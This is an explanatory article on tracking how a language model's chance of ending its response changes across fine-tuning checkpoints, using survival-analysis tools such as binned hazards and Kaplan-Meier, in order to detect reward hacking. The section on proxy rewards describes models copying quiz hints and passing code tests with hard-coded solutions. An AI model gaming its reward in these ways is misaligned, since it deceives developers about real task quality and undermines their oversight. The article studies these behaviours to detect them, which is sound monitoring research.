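# Using hazard models of termination to detect reward hacking during fine-tuning

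## How language models stop writing, and how fine-tuning can teach shortcuts

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the text in a very large collection, then train it further, or fine-tune it, to do things like answer questions or write working code. Much of fine-tuning consists of scoring the model's responses and adjusting the model to raise the scores. The score never measures exactly what the developers want, so the model can learn a shortcut, a behaviour that earns a high score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

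Hazard models are statistical models of the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. They can also describe when a language model's response ends, with time counted in tokens (pieces of text). A model that has found a shortcut may need more or less text than one that does the task properly, so changes in when a model stops might reveal that fine-tuning has taught it a shortcut.

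### Tokens and the end token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most developers build the list of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a toy example in which the string abcababc becomes dcddc when d replaces ab, and then ede when e replaces dc, reducing eight symbols to three. On English text, the same procedure starts with roughly a hundred characters and builds a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most of the common words are single tokens.

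To write, the model takes the prompt and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

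A language model's vocabulary includes an end token, often written EOS for "end of sequence", and the response ends when the model generates it. When Baptista and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a logic puzzle with the instruction to answer only yes or no, the raw output was "Yes" followed by the end token. No separate component checks whether an answer is complete. The model scores the end token in the same way as every other token, as *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) points out, and it becomes a plausible next token once the text has reached the kind of concluding phrase that tends to come last in the training data.

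Every step therefore includes a chance of stopping, even when the model continues. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that each step can be split into two draws without changing the model's behaviour. The first draw decides whether to stop, and the probability of stopping equals that of the end token. If the model continues, the second draw picks the next token from the rest of the vocabulary. These probabilities depend on the prompt and everything the model has written so far, so two responses of the same length can have very different chances of ending at the next step, for example when one has just reached its final answer and the other is in the middle of a calculation.

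Changing the end token's probability is enough to change how long a model writes. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) changes the length of captions from image-captioning models by adding a constant to the end token's score at every step. Under greedy decoding, a positive constant cuts the caption off at the first step where the end token's raised score is higher than every other token's, and the words before that point stay the same.

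### The token limit and the end of hidden reasoning

A model may go a very long time without producing the end token, so the software also sets a token limit, a maximum number of tokens per response. Apart from special cases such as a pause to call an outside tool, a response stops either because the model produces the end token or because the response reaches the limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page for programmers who use the company's Claude models, gives the two cases different labels. Its example of the second is a request to explain quantum physics with a limit of ten tokens.

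A list of lengths alone doesn't distinguish responses that ended from responses that were cut off. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines the length of a response as the position of the first end token, or the maximum length if there is no end token. This definition is convenient, and harmless for that paper's purposes. But it records every truncated response as exactly the maximum length, when nobody knows how long the response would have been.

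Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. A special marker closes this reasoning phase, and the end token later closes the whole response. Many services hide the reasoning from the user, but it still uses up tokens. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, warns that a response can hit the token limit before it contains any visible text, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models, with thinking switched on and the limit unchanged, often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. This seems to explain most of the drop in performance on three of the six datasets.

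The end-of-thinking marker also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning has ended. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied methods that save computation by inserting the marker early. They looked for responses in which the model kept reasoning inside its answer and later produced a second marker. For one 14-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, this never happened when the model produced the first marker itself. It happened about 40% of the time when the software inserted the marker early enough to cut more than 90% of the reasoning. Anyone who measures where models stop therefore has to specify which ending they mean. Here, "termination" alone means the end of the whole response.

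### Four ways to fine-tune a model

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. By running the same prompts through two checkpoints, they can see what the training in between changed. How training changes the model's stopping behavior depends partly on the training method.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict each response token by token, much as in the first stage of training, except that the model does not have to predict the prompt. The example responses finish with the end token, so the model learns where to stop by imitation. In an exercise in The RLHF Book, an online textbook on fine-tuning, readers train a small base model (one with no fine-tuning yet) on good responses and print its answers to a fixed set of prompts every 50 steps. At the start, the model rambles and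 repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and ends them properly.

Reinforcement learning from a learned reward model starts from human comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each response a single number, $r$. In the standard Bradley-Terry formulation, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The language model then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the goal as maximising the average of

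$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The score belongs to the response as a whole. The end token gets no mark of its own, and the algorithm has to estimate how much of the credit or blame belongs to stopping at that point.

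Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of human comparisons but does without the reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra: for a model that has fully maximised the objective above, the reward of a response can be read off from how much likelier that response has become relative to the frozen copy. Up to a constant that cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt, that reward is

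$$s(y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss, the quantity that training minimizes, which contains only the two models' probabilities. If people preferred response A to response B, the loss is $-\log \sigma(s(A) - s(B))$, and training lowers it by raising $s(A)$ relative to $s(B)$. Basic DPO trains the model on stored pairs of responses without having it write any of its own, so whatever it learns about stopping comes from where the stored responses stop.

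Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for tasks with checkable answers. For such tasks, a program can replace the reward model, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and GRPO compares each response's score with the group's average. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and two out of eight responses are right. The average is 0.25. Training makes the right responses more likely because they score 0.75 above the average, and the wrong ones less likely because they score 0.25 below it. The original version also rescales these differences. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the best-known older algorithm, trains an additional model to estimate how good each token was. GRPO does not need this additional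 model, and in its usual form it gives every token of a response, including the end token, the same credit.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is the score that training maximises as a stand-in for what the developers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as $r^\star(x,y)$ and the proxy as $\tilde r(x,y)$, and call the difference $r^\star - \tilde r$ the proxy gap. On their account, reward hacking occurs when training systematically moves probability towards responses that score well on the proxy but badly on the true objective.

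The gap has different causes in different methods. A learned reward model reduces many people's judgements, made in many contexts, to one number. It can learn to reward features such as an authoritative tone, which correlated with approval in the data but didn't cause it. A program that checks answers is less easily swayed by such features, but it usually checks only the final result, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

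*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) gives a simple example, a multiple-choice quiz in which some questions come with a hint. On those questions, the proxy reward is 1 if the model gives the hinted answer and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only for the correct answer, whether or not there is a hint. The two rewards differ only when the hint is wrong. A model can therefore get the full proxy reward on every hinted question by copying the hint, without working out the answer.

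Copying the hint is the shortcut here, and reward hacking means learning and using such shortcuts, so that proxy reward rises while real quality does not. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter definition, under which true performance has to fall. The looser definition is more useful for monitoring a training run, because a model that has stopped improving while its score climbs is already a problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions a more practical case from programming, in which language models pass tests with trivial or hard-coded solutions instead of the general, correct code the developers wanted.

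Models tend to start taking shortcuts partway through training. Raheja and Pochhi describe a typical pattern in which proxy reward keeps rising as the model drifts from its starting point, while true reward peaks and then declines. The penalty for drifting partly limits this, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the influence of an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. One training run can therefore produce a good checkpoint and later a worse one with a higher proxy reward. In the quiz, the experimenters know the right answers, so they can see the two rewards diverge. Developers usually have no answer key for what they really care about, so they have to look for indirect signs.

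### What a single average can hide

Mean response length is one of the easiest of these signs to measure, because software can count tokens without evaluating the content. Developers have reason to watch it during training because longer responses cost more to generate. Fine-tuning also normally changes length. Cheng and colleagues note that it teaches a model when to elaborate and when to stop, and that base models often write less than fine-tuned ones. Verbosity is also a known shortcut, since some reward models favour long answers. If the average suddenly doubles or collapses, somebody should read the responses to find out why.

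An unchanged average is much less informative. In an invented example using the same quiz, an early checkpoint works through every question in about 400 tokens. A later one copies the hint on half of the questions, using 50 tokens each, and writes 750 tokens on each of the others. The mean is still 400, so a developer who plots only the mean would miss the change.

Separate papers describe the parts of a possible remedy, but nobody has yet published a test of the whole. At each checkpoint, researchers would estimate the termination hazard, which is the probability that a response ends at a given position if it has not ended earlier. They would then compare the hazard at each position across checkpoints and, where it has changed, read the responses that end there to find out why.

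## The termination hazard, and what it shows that mean length does not

Let $T$ be the position of the end token in a response, counting from the first token the model writes. In symbols, the termination hazard at position $t$ is

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t).$$

Suppose 960 of 1,000 responses end before position 300, and ten end exactly there. Those ten are 1% of all responses, but only 40 responses reached position 300, so the hazard there is 10/40, or 0.25.

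To get past position $t$, a response has to continue at every position up to and including $t$. The share of responses that do so is the survival function,

$$S(t) = P(T > t) = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(s)\bigr),$$

with $S(0) = 1$. These are standard formulas for events that happen in discrete steps, and *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* gives them in the same form. Conventions differ slightly, though. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, write $S_t$ for the share of responses that reach position $t$, which shifts everything by one token.

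Mean length follows from the survival function. A response whose end token is at position $T$ is unfinished after 0 tokens, after 1 token, and so on up to $T-1$ tokens, so it contributes to exactly $T$ of the terms $S(0), S(1), S(2), \ldots$ Averaging over responses gives

$$E[T] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} S(t).$$

The mean is therefore the area under the survival curve, and curves with very different shapes can have the same area.

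### Two checkpoints with the same mean

In a hypothetical example, checkpoints A and B each generate 1,000 responses to the same prompts. The table divides the positions into four equal intervals.

| Interval | A: still running | A: end here | A: hazard | B: still running | B: end here | B: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 900 | 400 | 0.44 | 600 | 100 | 0.17 |
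| 3 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 1 |

Adding up the survival function gives a mean of 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.5 intervals for A, and 1 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.5 intervals for B. The median doesn't help either, since half of the responses have ended after two intervals in both cases. The hazards are very different. B is four times as likely as A to stop in the first interval, and much less likely to stop in the second and third. (The hazard of 1 in the last interval only means that every response had ended by then.)

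A developer who saw this would want to read the 400 responses that B ended in the first interval. They might be copied hints, as in the quiz, or good short answers to easy questions. The later intervals are harder to interpret because B's 600 remaining responses may answer a different mix of prompts from A's 900.

The standard deviation would have shown this change, as it rises from about 0.8 to 1.4 intervals, but it can miss others. Suppose the numbers of responses ending in four successive intervals are 200, 200, 500 and 100 for one checkpoint and 100, 500, 200 and 200 for another. The means and standard deviations are equal, but the hazard in the second interval is 0.25 for the first checkpoint and 0.56 for the second.

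### Why not just plot the lengths?

All of these hazards come from counts that a histogram of lengths would also contain. Since $P(T = t) = S(t-1)\,h(t)$, anyone with the hazards can work out the histogram, and vice versa. *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, a methods article for psychologists who time people's reactions, likewise notes that a hazard function completely describes the shape of a distribution. So a hazard function estimated by counting endings contains more information than the mean length, but no more than the lengths themselves.

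The hazard is mainly more convenient than the histogram, because it shows where a change happened. If only the first hazard of checkpoint A rises, from 0.10 to 0.40, the number of responses ending in each interval changes from 100, 400, 400 and 100 to about 400, 267, 267 and 67. Every bar of the histogram moves, but the hazard changes only in the first interval, which is the only one where the model's stopping behaviour changed.

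Hazards are also more robust to a token limit than mean length is. A limit at the end of the third interval makes it impossible to calculate the mean length of A or B, but it doesn't change the first three hazards.

### Counting endings and averaging probabilities

The simpler of two ways to estimate the hazard is to divide the number of responses that end at a position by the number that reach it. Medical statisticians do the same with patients. For instance, *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* describes estimating each month's hazard of death as the number of deaths that month divided by the number of patients alive at the end of the previous month.

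The other way uses the fact that a language model computes its own probability of stopping at every step, which doctors don't have for their patients. Write $e_t$ for the end token's probability at position $t$, given the prompt and the text so far. The text so far already determines whether the response is still running, so the law of total expectation gives

$$h(t) = E\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{T = t\} \mid T \ge t\bigr] = E\bigl[e_t \mid T \ge t\bigr],$$

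where $\mathbf{1}\{T=t\}$ is 1 if the response ends at $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The pooled hazard of a set of responses is therefore the average end-token probability among those still running. To estimate it, researchers can store $e_t$ while the model writes, then average.

Averaging is usually more precise because it removes the randomness of the final draw. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for the KL divergence, the reinforcement learning objective's measure of drift. Replacing a sampled token with its expected contribution keeps the estimate unbiased and never increases its variance. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses the same method to estimate how uncertain a model is about its next several tokens, and gets very low variance from only two to four sampled continuations.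 *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) also reduces variance by reusing next-token probabilities saved during sampling. None of these papers estimates a termination hazard, but the same argument applies directly.

Averaging end-token probabilities estimates the hazard more precisely than counting endings, by an amount that depends on how the probabilities vary. Suppose 1,000 responses are running, and about ten of them have just finished a sentence that could be the last. Those ten have an end-token probability of 0.2 and the rest have practically zero, so the hazard is 0.002. Counting endings estimates it with a standard error of 0.0014, and averaging with a standard error of 0.0006, so counting would need about five times as many responses to be equally precise. If every end-token probability were close to 0 or 1, the two methods would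 be almost equally precise.

The average is correct only if it uses the probabilities that the software sampled from, which are often not the model's raw ones. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the nucleus threshold is 0.95 and the model gives a comma a probability of 0.96 and the end token 0.01. The software keeps only the comma, so the response cannot end there and the true hazard is zero. If the end token has a probability of 0.30 at another position, and the kept tokens, including the end token, add up to 0.96, rescaling raises the end token's probability to 0.31.

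These settings can make a large difference. In *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old model, on Wikipedia articles and measured how often its continuations failed to end within 1,000 tokens. For the same fine-tuned model, the rate was 27% with greedy decoding, 25% with nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.2, 14% at a threshold of 0.4, and zero with top-k sampling at $k = 2$ or $k = 4$.

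Researchers therefore have to apply the temperature and any top-k or nucleus filter before averaging the probabilities, and keep the settings the same for all checkpoints. If the software accepts several stop tokens, they have to add up the probabilities of all of them. To check the settings, they can sum the end-token probabilities of all running responses over a stretch of text. The total should roughly equal the number of endings in that stretch. If the two keep differing by more than chance would explain, the settings probably don't match those used to generate the responses.

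### What the probabilities add to the lengths

End-token probabilities contain information that the lengths don't, so the objection that hazards only re-express the lengths doesn't apply to them. Suppose half of the responses that reach some position end there. Each response may have had an end-token probability of 0.5 at that position, or half may have had a probability of 1 and the other half a probability of 0. The lengths would be the same in both cases. But if the probabilities are all 0 or 1, whether the model stops depends on something in the text, and a developer can read the texts to find out what.

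The end-token probability also varies widely within a single response. Choi and colleagues plotted it for GPT-2 on real Wikipedia text and found that it jumps where the text could end, such as after a full stop, and falls again when the text continues. They explain why with two training examples, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." A model that has learned from both should have a fair chance of stopping after "boy", and a much lower one after writing the comma. A list of lengths records only where each response stopped, so it leaves out the earlier points where the end-token probability rose but the response continued.

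End-token probabilities might give an earlier warning than counts of actual stops. Suppose fine-tuning has begun to teach a model to stop right after a bare answer, and the end-token probability at that point has risen from 0.001 to 0.01. If a few dozen responses reach that point, most likely none will stop there, so the tenfold rise would appear in the stored probabilities but not in the counts. The raw probabilities are worth storing as well as the filtered ones, because top-k and nucleus filters set small probabilities to zero. Nobody has yet tested whether the probabilities give an earlier warning on a training run with a known shortcut.

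### Grouping positions into bins

A hazard estimated separately at each position would be very noisy. With 1,000 responses still running and a hazard of 0.002 per token, about two responses end at each position on average. By chance alone, about one position in seven has no endings and about as many have four or more, so a plot of these estimates would show many spikes.

Grouping positions into bins reduces the random error. The hazard of a bin is the probability that a response ends in it, given that the response had not ended before the bin. For a bin of 50 tokens, this is $1 - 0.998^{50}$, or about 0.095. About 95 of the 1,000 responses therefore end in the bin, and the random error is around 10% of that number, compared with 70% for a single position. *Survival prediction models*, an introduction to the method for medical data, defines the hazard over intervals in the same way and notes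 that this makes it an ordinary probability between zero and one.

Wider bins lower the resolution of the hazard curve, but narrower bins need more responses. A bin of 200 tokens would be too wide to separate a copied answer that ends at token 50 from a short but honest derivation that ends at token 180. *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data* describes the same trade-off in psychology, where a fine-grained hazard curve takes at least 1,000 trials per person and condition, more than most studies have. Averaging end-token probabilities allows somewhat narrower bins for the same number of responses.

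The bins also have to stay at fixed token positions across checkpoints. Shi and colleagues use bins whose width is 5% of the mean length, which is sensible for studying one prompt and one model. Across checkpoints, however, a change in the mean would move these bins and could look like a change in the hazard.

Binned data also suit ordinary regression. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* describes how estimating a discrete hazard becomes a yes-or-no classification problem. Each response provides one row of data for every bin it reaches, labelled "yes" if the response ended in that bin and "no" otherwise. A logistic regression on these rows can account for the type or difficulty of the prompt.

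### What length distributions look like

If response lengths followed a simple formula, researchers could estimate its two or three parameters instead of using bins. Several teams have looked for such a formula, mostly to help servers schedule requests, but they disagree.

Shi and colleagues sampled 200 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 300 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For most prompts, the lengths roughly followed a bell curve with a slight right skew. The standard deviation was typically about 15% of the mean. This rules out a constant hazard, which would make the standard deviation about as large as the mean. For one prompt with a mean of 1,946 tokens, the binned hazard rose from about 0 to about 1 over roughly 350 tokens. They attribute this pattern to responses being made of many segments, such as sentences or reasoning steps, whose number varies moderately around an average.

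*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) found a quite different pattern in 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from another collection of chatbot conversations. The standard deviation of length averaged 109% of the mean, and the longest tenth of the responses contained 36% of the total length. An exponential distribution, which corresponds to a constant hazard, passed a test of fit for only 10.7% of prompts. The log-t distribution, which allows for rare, extremely long responses, passed for 93.1%. The paper's explanation is that generation is much less likely to stop after some texts than others. For example, a model that has opened a bracket in a structured data file will hardly ever stop before closing it. Such texts make up a growing share of the responses still running, so under the paper's assumptions the hazard eventually falls as length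 increases.

So one study finds that the hazard rises steeply, and the other implies that it eventually falls. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference, because the scheduling paper works mainly with Llama 3 models and Shi and colleagues also tested Llama3-8B, where the standard deviation was only about a fifth of the mean. Differences in prompts and sampling settings may explain some of it. Very long responses do occur. When Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, asked GPT-4o thousands of factual questions at a temperature of 0.7, about 95% of the answers had fewer than 109 words, but the longest had 680.

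The pattern changes again when output lengths are pooled across many prompts. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service and found that exponential distributions fit output lengths well for all but one of the ordinary language models. Taken literally, this means the chance of stopping doesn't depend on how much the model has already written. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) also reports good exponential fits for most categories of task.

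However, the pooled hazard can be constant even when each prompt's hazard rises steeply. Suppose half of all prompts always get answers one interval long, a quarter get answers two intervals long, an eighth get three, and so on. Each prompt's hazard is 0 until the last interval of its answer, when it jumps to 1. Across all prompts, half of the responses still running end in each interval, so the mixture of prompts alone produces a constant pooled hazard of 0.5.

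The mixture can also change while the model stays the same. Xiang and colleagues found that the average output length of one workload varied by a factor of up to 1.46 within a day, and they trace such shifts largely to a few big customers whose request volumes vary over time. Live traffic is therefore a poor basis for comparing checkpoints. A developer would do better to run the same stored prompts through each checkpoint and draw separate curves for groups of similar prompts. Since no formula has fitted everything, estimating the hazard bin by bin seems safer.

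### Predicting length before the response ends

Some researchers have already used end-token probabilities as hazards, but for saving computation rather than for monitoring. They used diffusion language models, which start from a row of blank positions and fill them in over many passes, in any order. The software has to set the row's length in advance, usually to a generous maximum, so the model spends much of its time on positions it doesn't need.

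Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui (2026), in *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models*, run the model once over a long blank sequence and record the end token's probability at each position. They treat these probabilities as hazards, combine them into a survival function, and sum that function to get an expected length for the prompt. They then use this length for the real run. Across five sets of reasoning and programming problems, this made generation with LLaDA and Dream 3.1 to 6.6 times faster, while accuracy stayed about the same. On a set of school mathematics problems, LLaDA's time per question fell from 91 seconds to 16.

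They also gave every question in a set the same length, the average of their predictions. On BBH, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, accuracy was about three points lower than with a separate prediction for each question. The differences on the other sets were mostly within the margin of error.

The hazards in this method are approximate because the model assigns them before it has written anything, and the calculation treats positions as independent. A left-to-right model doesn't need this assumption, because it computes each end-token probability after reading the actual text. Diffusion models can also leave text after an end token. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found this in 7 out of 1,000 answers when LLaDA filled in one token at a time. Filling in several tokens at once can make the problem worse, because the model may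 write a word before it places an end token earlier in the text.

Left-to-right models also contain information about length well before they stop. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token. The probes used weighted sums of these numbers to predict how many tokens remained. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, always guessing the median gave an average error of 70 tokens. Making one prediction at the end of the prompt and counting down from it gave 44, and making a fresh prediction at every token gave 37. Adding the probe's direction to the model's hidden states made its responses longer, and subtracting it made them shorter.

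Other work also finds information about length or position in models' hidden states. *LARFT* (2026) could predict response length from the hidden state at the first generated token, but only from about the tenth layer onwards. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) also predicts length from hidden states, which it combines in a special way. When Shi and colleagues tried a version of this method on their prompts, its average error was 467 tokens, against 169 for a simpler predictor. They calculate that, because the model samples randomly, no prediction made before generation starts could have an average error below about 130 tokens on those prompts. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) found that models trained to predict the end token arrange their hidden states by position in the text and perform worse on longer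 texts than models trained without it.

Merzouk and colleagues also examined points where a model changes course partway through a response. In responses from Qwen3-4B, the predicted remaining length jumped by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait" and barely moved at comparable positions elsewhere. There were only 55 such cases, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may simply have learned to react to that word.

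Remaining length depends on all the hazards still to come, while the end-token probability concerns only the next step. A probe for remaining length might therefore detect a learned shortcut at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Merzouk and colleagues didn't compare checkpoints from a training run, so this is also untested. They used only responses that ended naturally, and their probes often failed on unfamiliar material. Probes trained on one ordinary dataset beat the constant guess on another in 29 of 44 cases, but those trained on artificial counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. A developer would probably have to train a new probe for each checkpoint, whereas the model already computes the end-token probability at every step.

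## Responses cut off by the token limit

When a response hits the token limit, its recorded length is only a minimum for the length it would have reached without the limit. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive.

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) asked a small Qwen model a competition mathematics question several times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The question was to find the least odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$. One response gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens, and another gave a wrong answer after 3,032. A third was still testing small primes when it hit the limit. If $T$ is the length a response would have had without the limit and $C$ is the limit, researchers see only the smaller, $\min(T, C)$, and the software's label for why the response stopped.

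Two common mistakes in handling responses cut off by the token limit are dropping them and counting the limit as their full length. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) excludes every response that hits the limit of 7,168 tokens from its benchmark of formatting errors. That makes sense for judging the format of complete documents, but in a study of length it would remove the longest responses. Zhu and colleagues' definition makes the second mistake.

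Both can badly mislead someone comparing checkpoints. Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens. An old checkpoint ends half of its responses at 400 tokens and half at 900. A new one ends half at 300 and, without the limit, would end the other half at 3,000.

| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True mean length | 650 | 1,650 |
| Mean if the limit counts as the length | 650 | 650 |
| Mean without the cut-off responses | 650 | 300 |

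Treating cut-off responses as if they had ended at the token limit completely hides the change between the old and new checkpoints. Dropping those responses makes the new checkpoint's responses look less than half as long as the old one's, when they are really two and a half times as long.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

The Kaplan-Meier estimator avoids both mistakes by using each response up to the point where observation stopped. Let $d_i$ be the number of responses that end at position $t_i$, and $n_i$ the number still running when they reach it. The estimated survival function is

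$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

This is the earlier product formula for $S(t)$, with each hazard estimated by counting endings. A cut-off response is included in $n_i$ at every position up to its limit, then leaves the calculation without counting as an ending.

Suppose each checkpoint in the example generates 1,000 responses. For the old checkpoint, 500 responses end at position 400, where the curve falls to 0.5, and the other 500 end at position 900, where it falls to 0. For the new checkpoint, the curve falls to 0.5 at position 300 and stays there until the estimate stops at the 1,000-token limit, with half of the responses still running.

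When every response has the same limit, as here, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is the share of responses still running, so the formula is needed only when limits differ. Suppose 40 of 100 responses end at 300 tokens, 30 hit a limit at 500, 15 end at 800 and 15 end at 900. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still running after 800 tokens is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$. Treating the cut-off responses as if they had ended at 500 tokens gives 0.15, and dropping them gives 0.21.

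Averaging end-token probabilities also works with cut-off responses. A response cut off at 500 tokens still provides 500 end-token probabilities, which belong in the averages for those positions.

### What happens beyond the limit

No method can determine from these records alone what would have happened after the limit. The unfinished half of the new checkpoint's responses might all have ended at 1,001 tokens, all ended at 3,000, or never ended. The true mean length would then be 650.5 tokens, 1,650 tokens or infinite, but the first 1,000 tokens could be the same in all three cases.

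Extrapolating the curve requires an assumption about its shape, and the studies of length distributions described earlier disagree about that shape. The choice can greatly affect the result. The log-t distribution, which fitted best in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, has an infinite mean, so extrapolating with it gives no usable average.

Some responses might never end. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, generated 45,000 answers to mathematics problems with three models and a limit of 65,536 tokens. Only 31 hit the limit, but 25 of those were repeating the same text in an exact loop. Six of the 31 came from a Llama model with a median length of 463 tokens, and those six add 26 tokens to the average over its 15,000 responses. If they had kept looping up to a limit ten times as high, they would have added 262.

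A safer summary is the restricted mean, which is the average length up to a chosen position $L$ inside the observed window:

$$E[\min(T, L)] = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} S(t).$$

The scheduling paper also uses the restricted mean, because a server never generates more than the limit. With $L = 1{,}000$, the restricted mean is 650 for both checkpoints in the example. Counting the limit as the length of each cut-off response gives a correct restricted mean when all responses share one limit, but it is a mistake to call the result the mean length.

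Like any average, a restricted mean can hide changes. With $L = 500$, it is 450 for the old checkpoint and 400 for the new one, which shows that the new one stops earlier in some cases. The restricted mean should always appear with the share of responses still running at $L$.

### A simulation on dialogue data

Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length*, tested the Kaplan-Meier estimator on complete conversations between people and a chatbot, so the estimates could be compared with the true lengths. He treated the chatbot's last turn as the response and everything before it as the prompt, and set a limit of 512 tokens for the two together. If they exceeded the limit, he kept only the part of the response that fit and marked it as censored. He left out prompts that reached the limit by themselves.

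The task was to estimate the share of responses shorter than 256 tokens. The true share was 0.491 in both the training and test splits.

| Method | Training split: estimate | Training split: error | Test split: estimate | Test split: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the cut-off length as the full length | 0.527 | 0.036 | 0.598 | 0.107 |
| Drop cut-off responses | 0.601 | 0.110 | 0.653 | 0.162 |
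| Kaplan-Meier | 0.480 | 0.011 | 0.466 | 0.025 |

The Kaplan-Meier error was less than a third of the next best method's on both splits. Both simpler methods underestimated response length, as the theory predicts. These results come from one dataset with one window size, and Nagpal doesn't report margins of error.

He also suggests calculating the mean length from the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve. That works only if the curve reaches zero inside the window. Otherwise, the area is a restricted mean.

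### When prompts and responses share a window

The Kaplan-Meier estimator assumes that censoring is independent of length, so that responses cut off at a given position would have continued in the same way as those still running there. A fixed limit on the response alone satisfies this assumption because every response has the same limit. A window shared with the prompt may not, since a long prompt leaves less room for the response. If long prompts also tend to get long answers, the responses that would have run longest are cut off earliest.

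Suppose 50 prompts are short enough to leave plenty of room for the answers, half of which end at 200 tokens and half at 400. Another 50 prompts are so long that only 300 tokens remain, although their answers would all have run to 600. The estimated survival function falls to 0.75 at position 200. The 50 long answers are then cut off at 300, and all 25 remaining responses end at 400, so the estimate falls to zero. Without the limit, half of the responses would still have been running after position 400. The estimated hazard at that position is 1, but the true hazard is one third.

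The relationship between prompt length and response length varies across datasets. Among the seven in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, the programming set LiveCodeBench has both the longest prompts and the longest responses on average. But IFEval, which tests instruction following, has the second-longest responses although its prompts are among the shortest. In Nagpal's simulation, a tendency for longer prompts to get longer responses would have pushed the estimates above the true value. Both estimates were below it, so either this tendency was absent or something else outweighed it.

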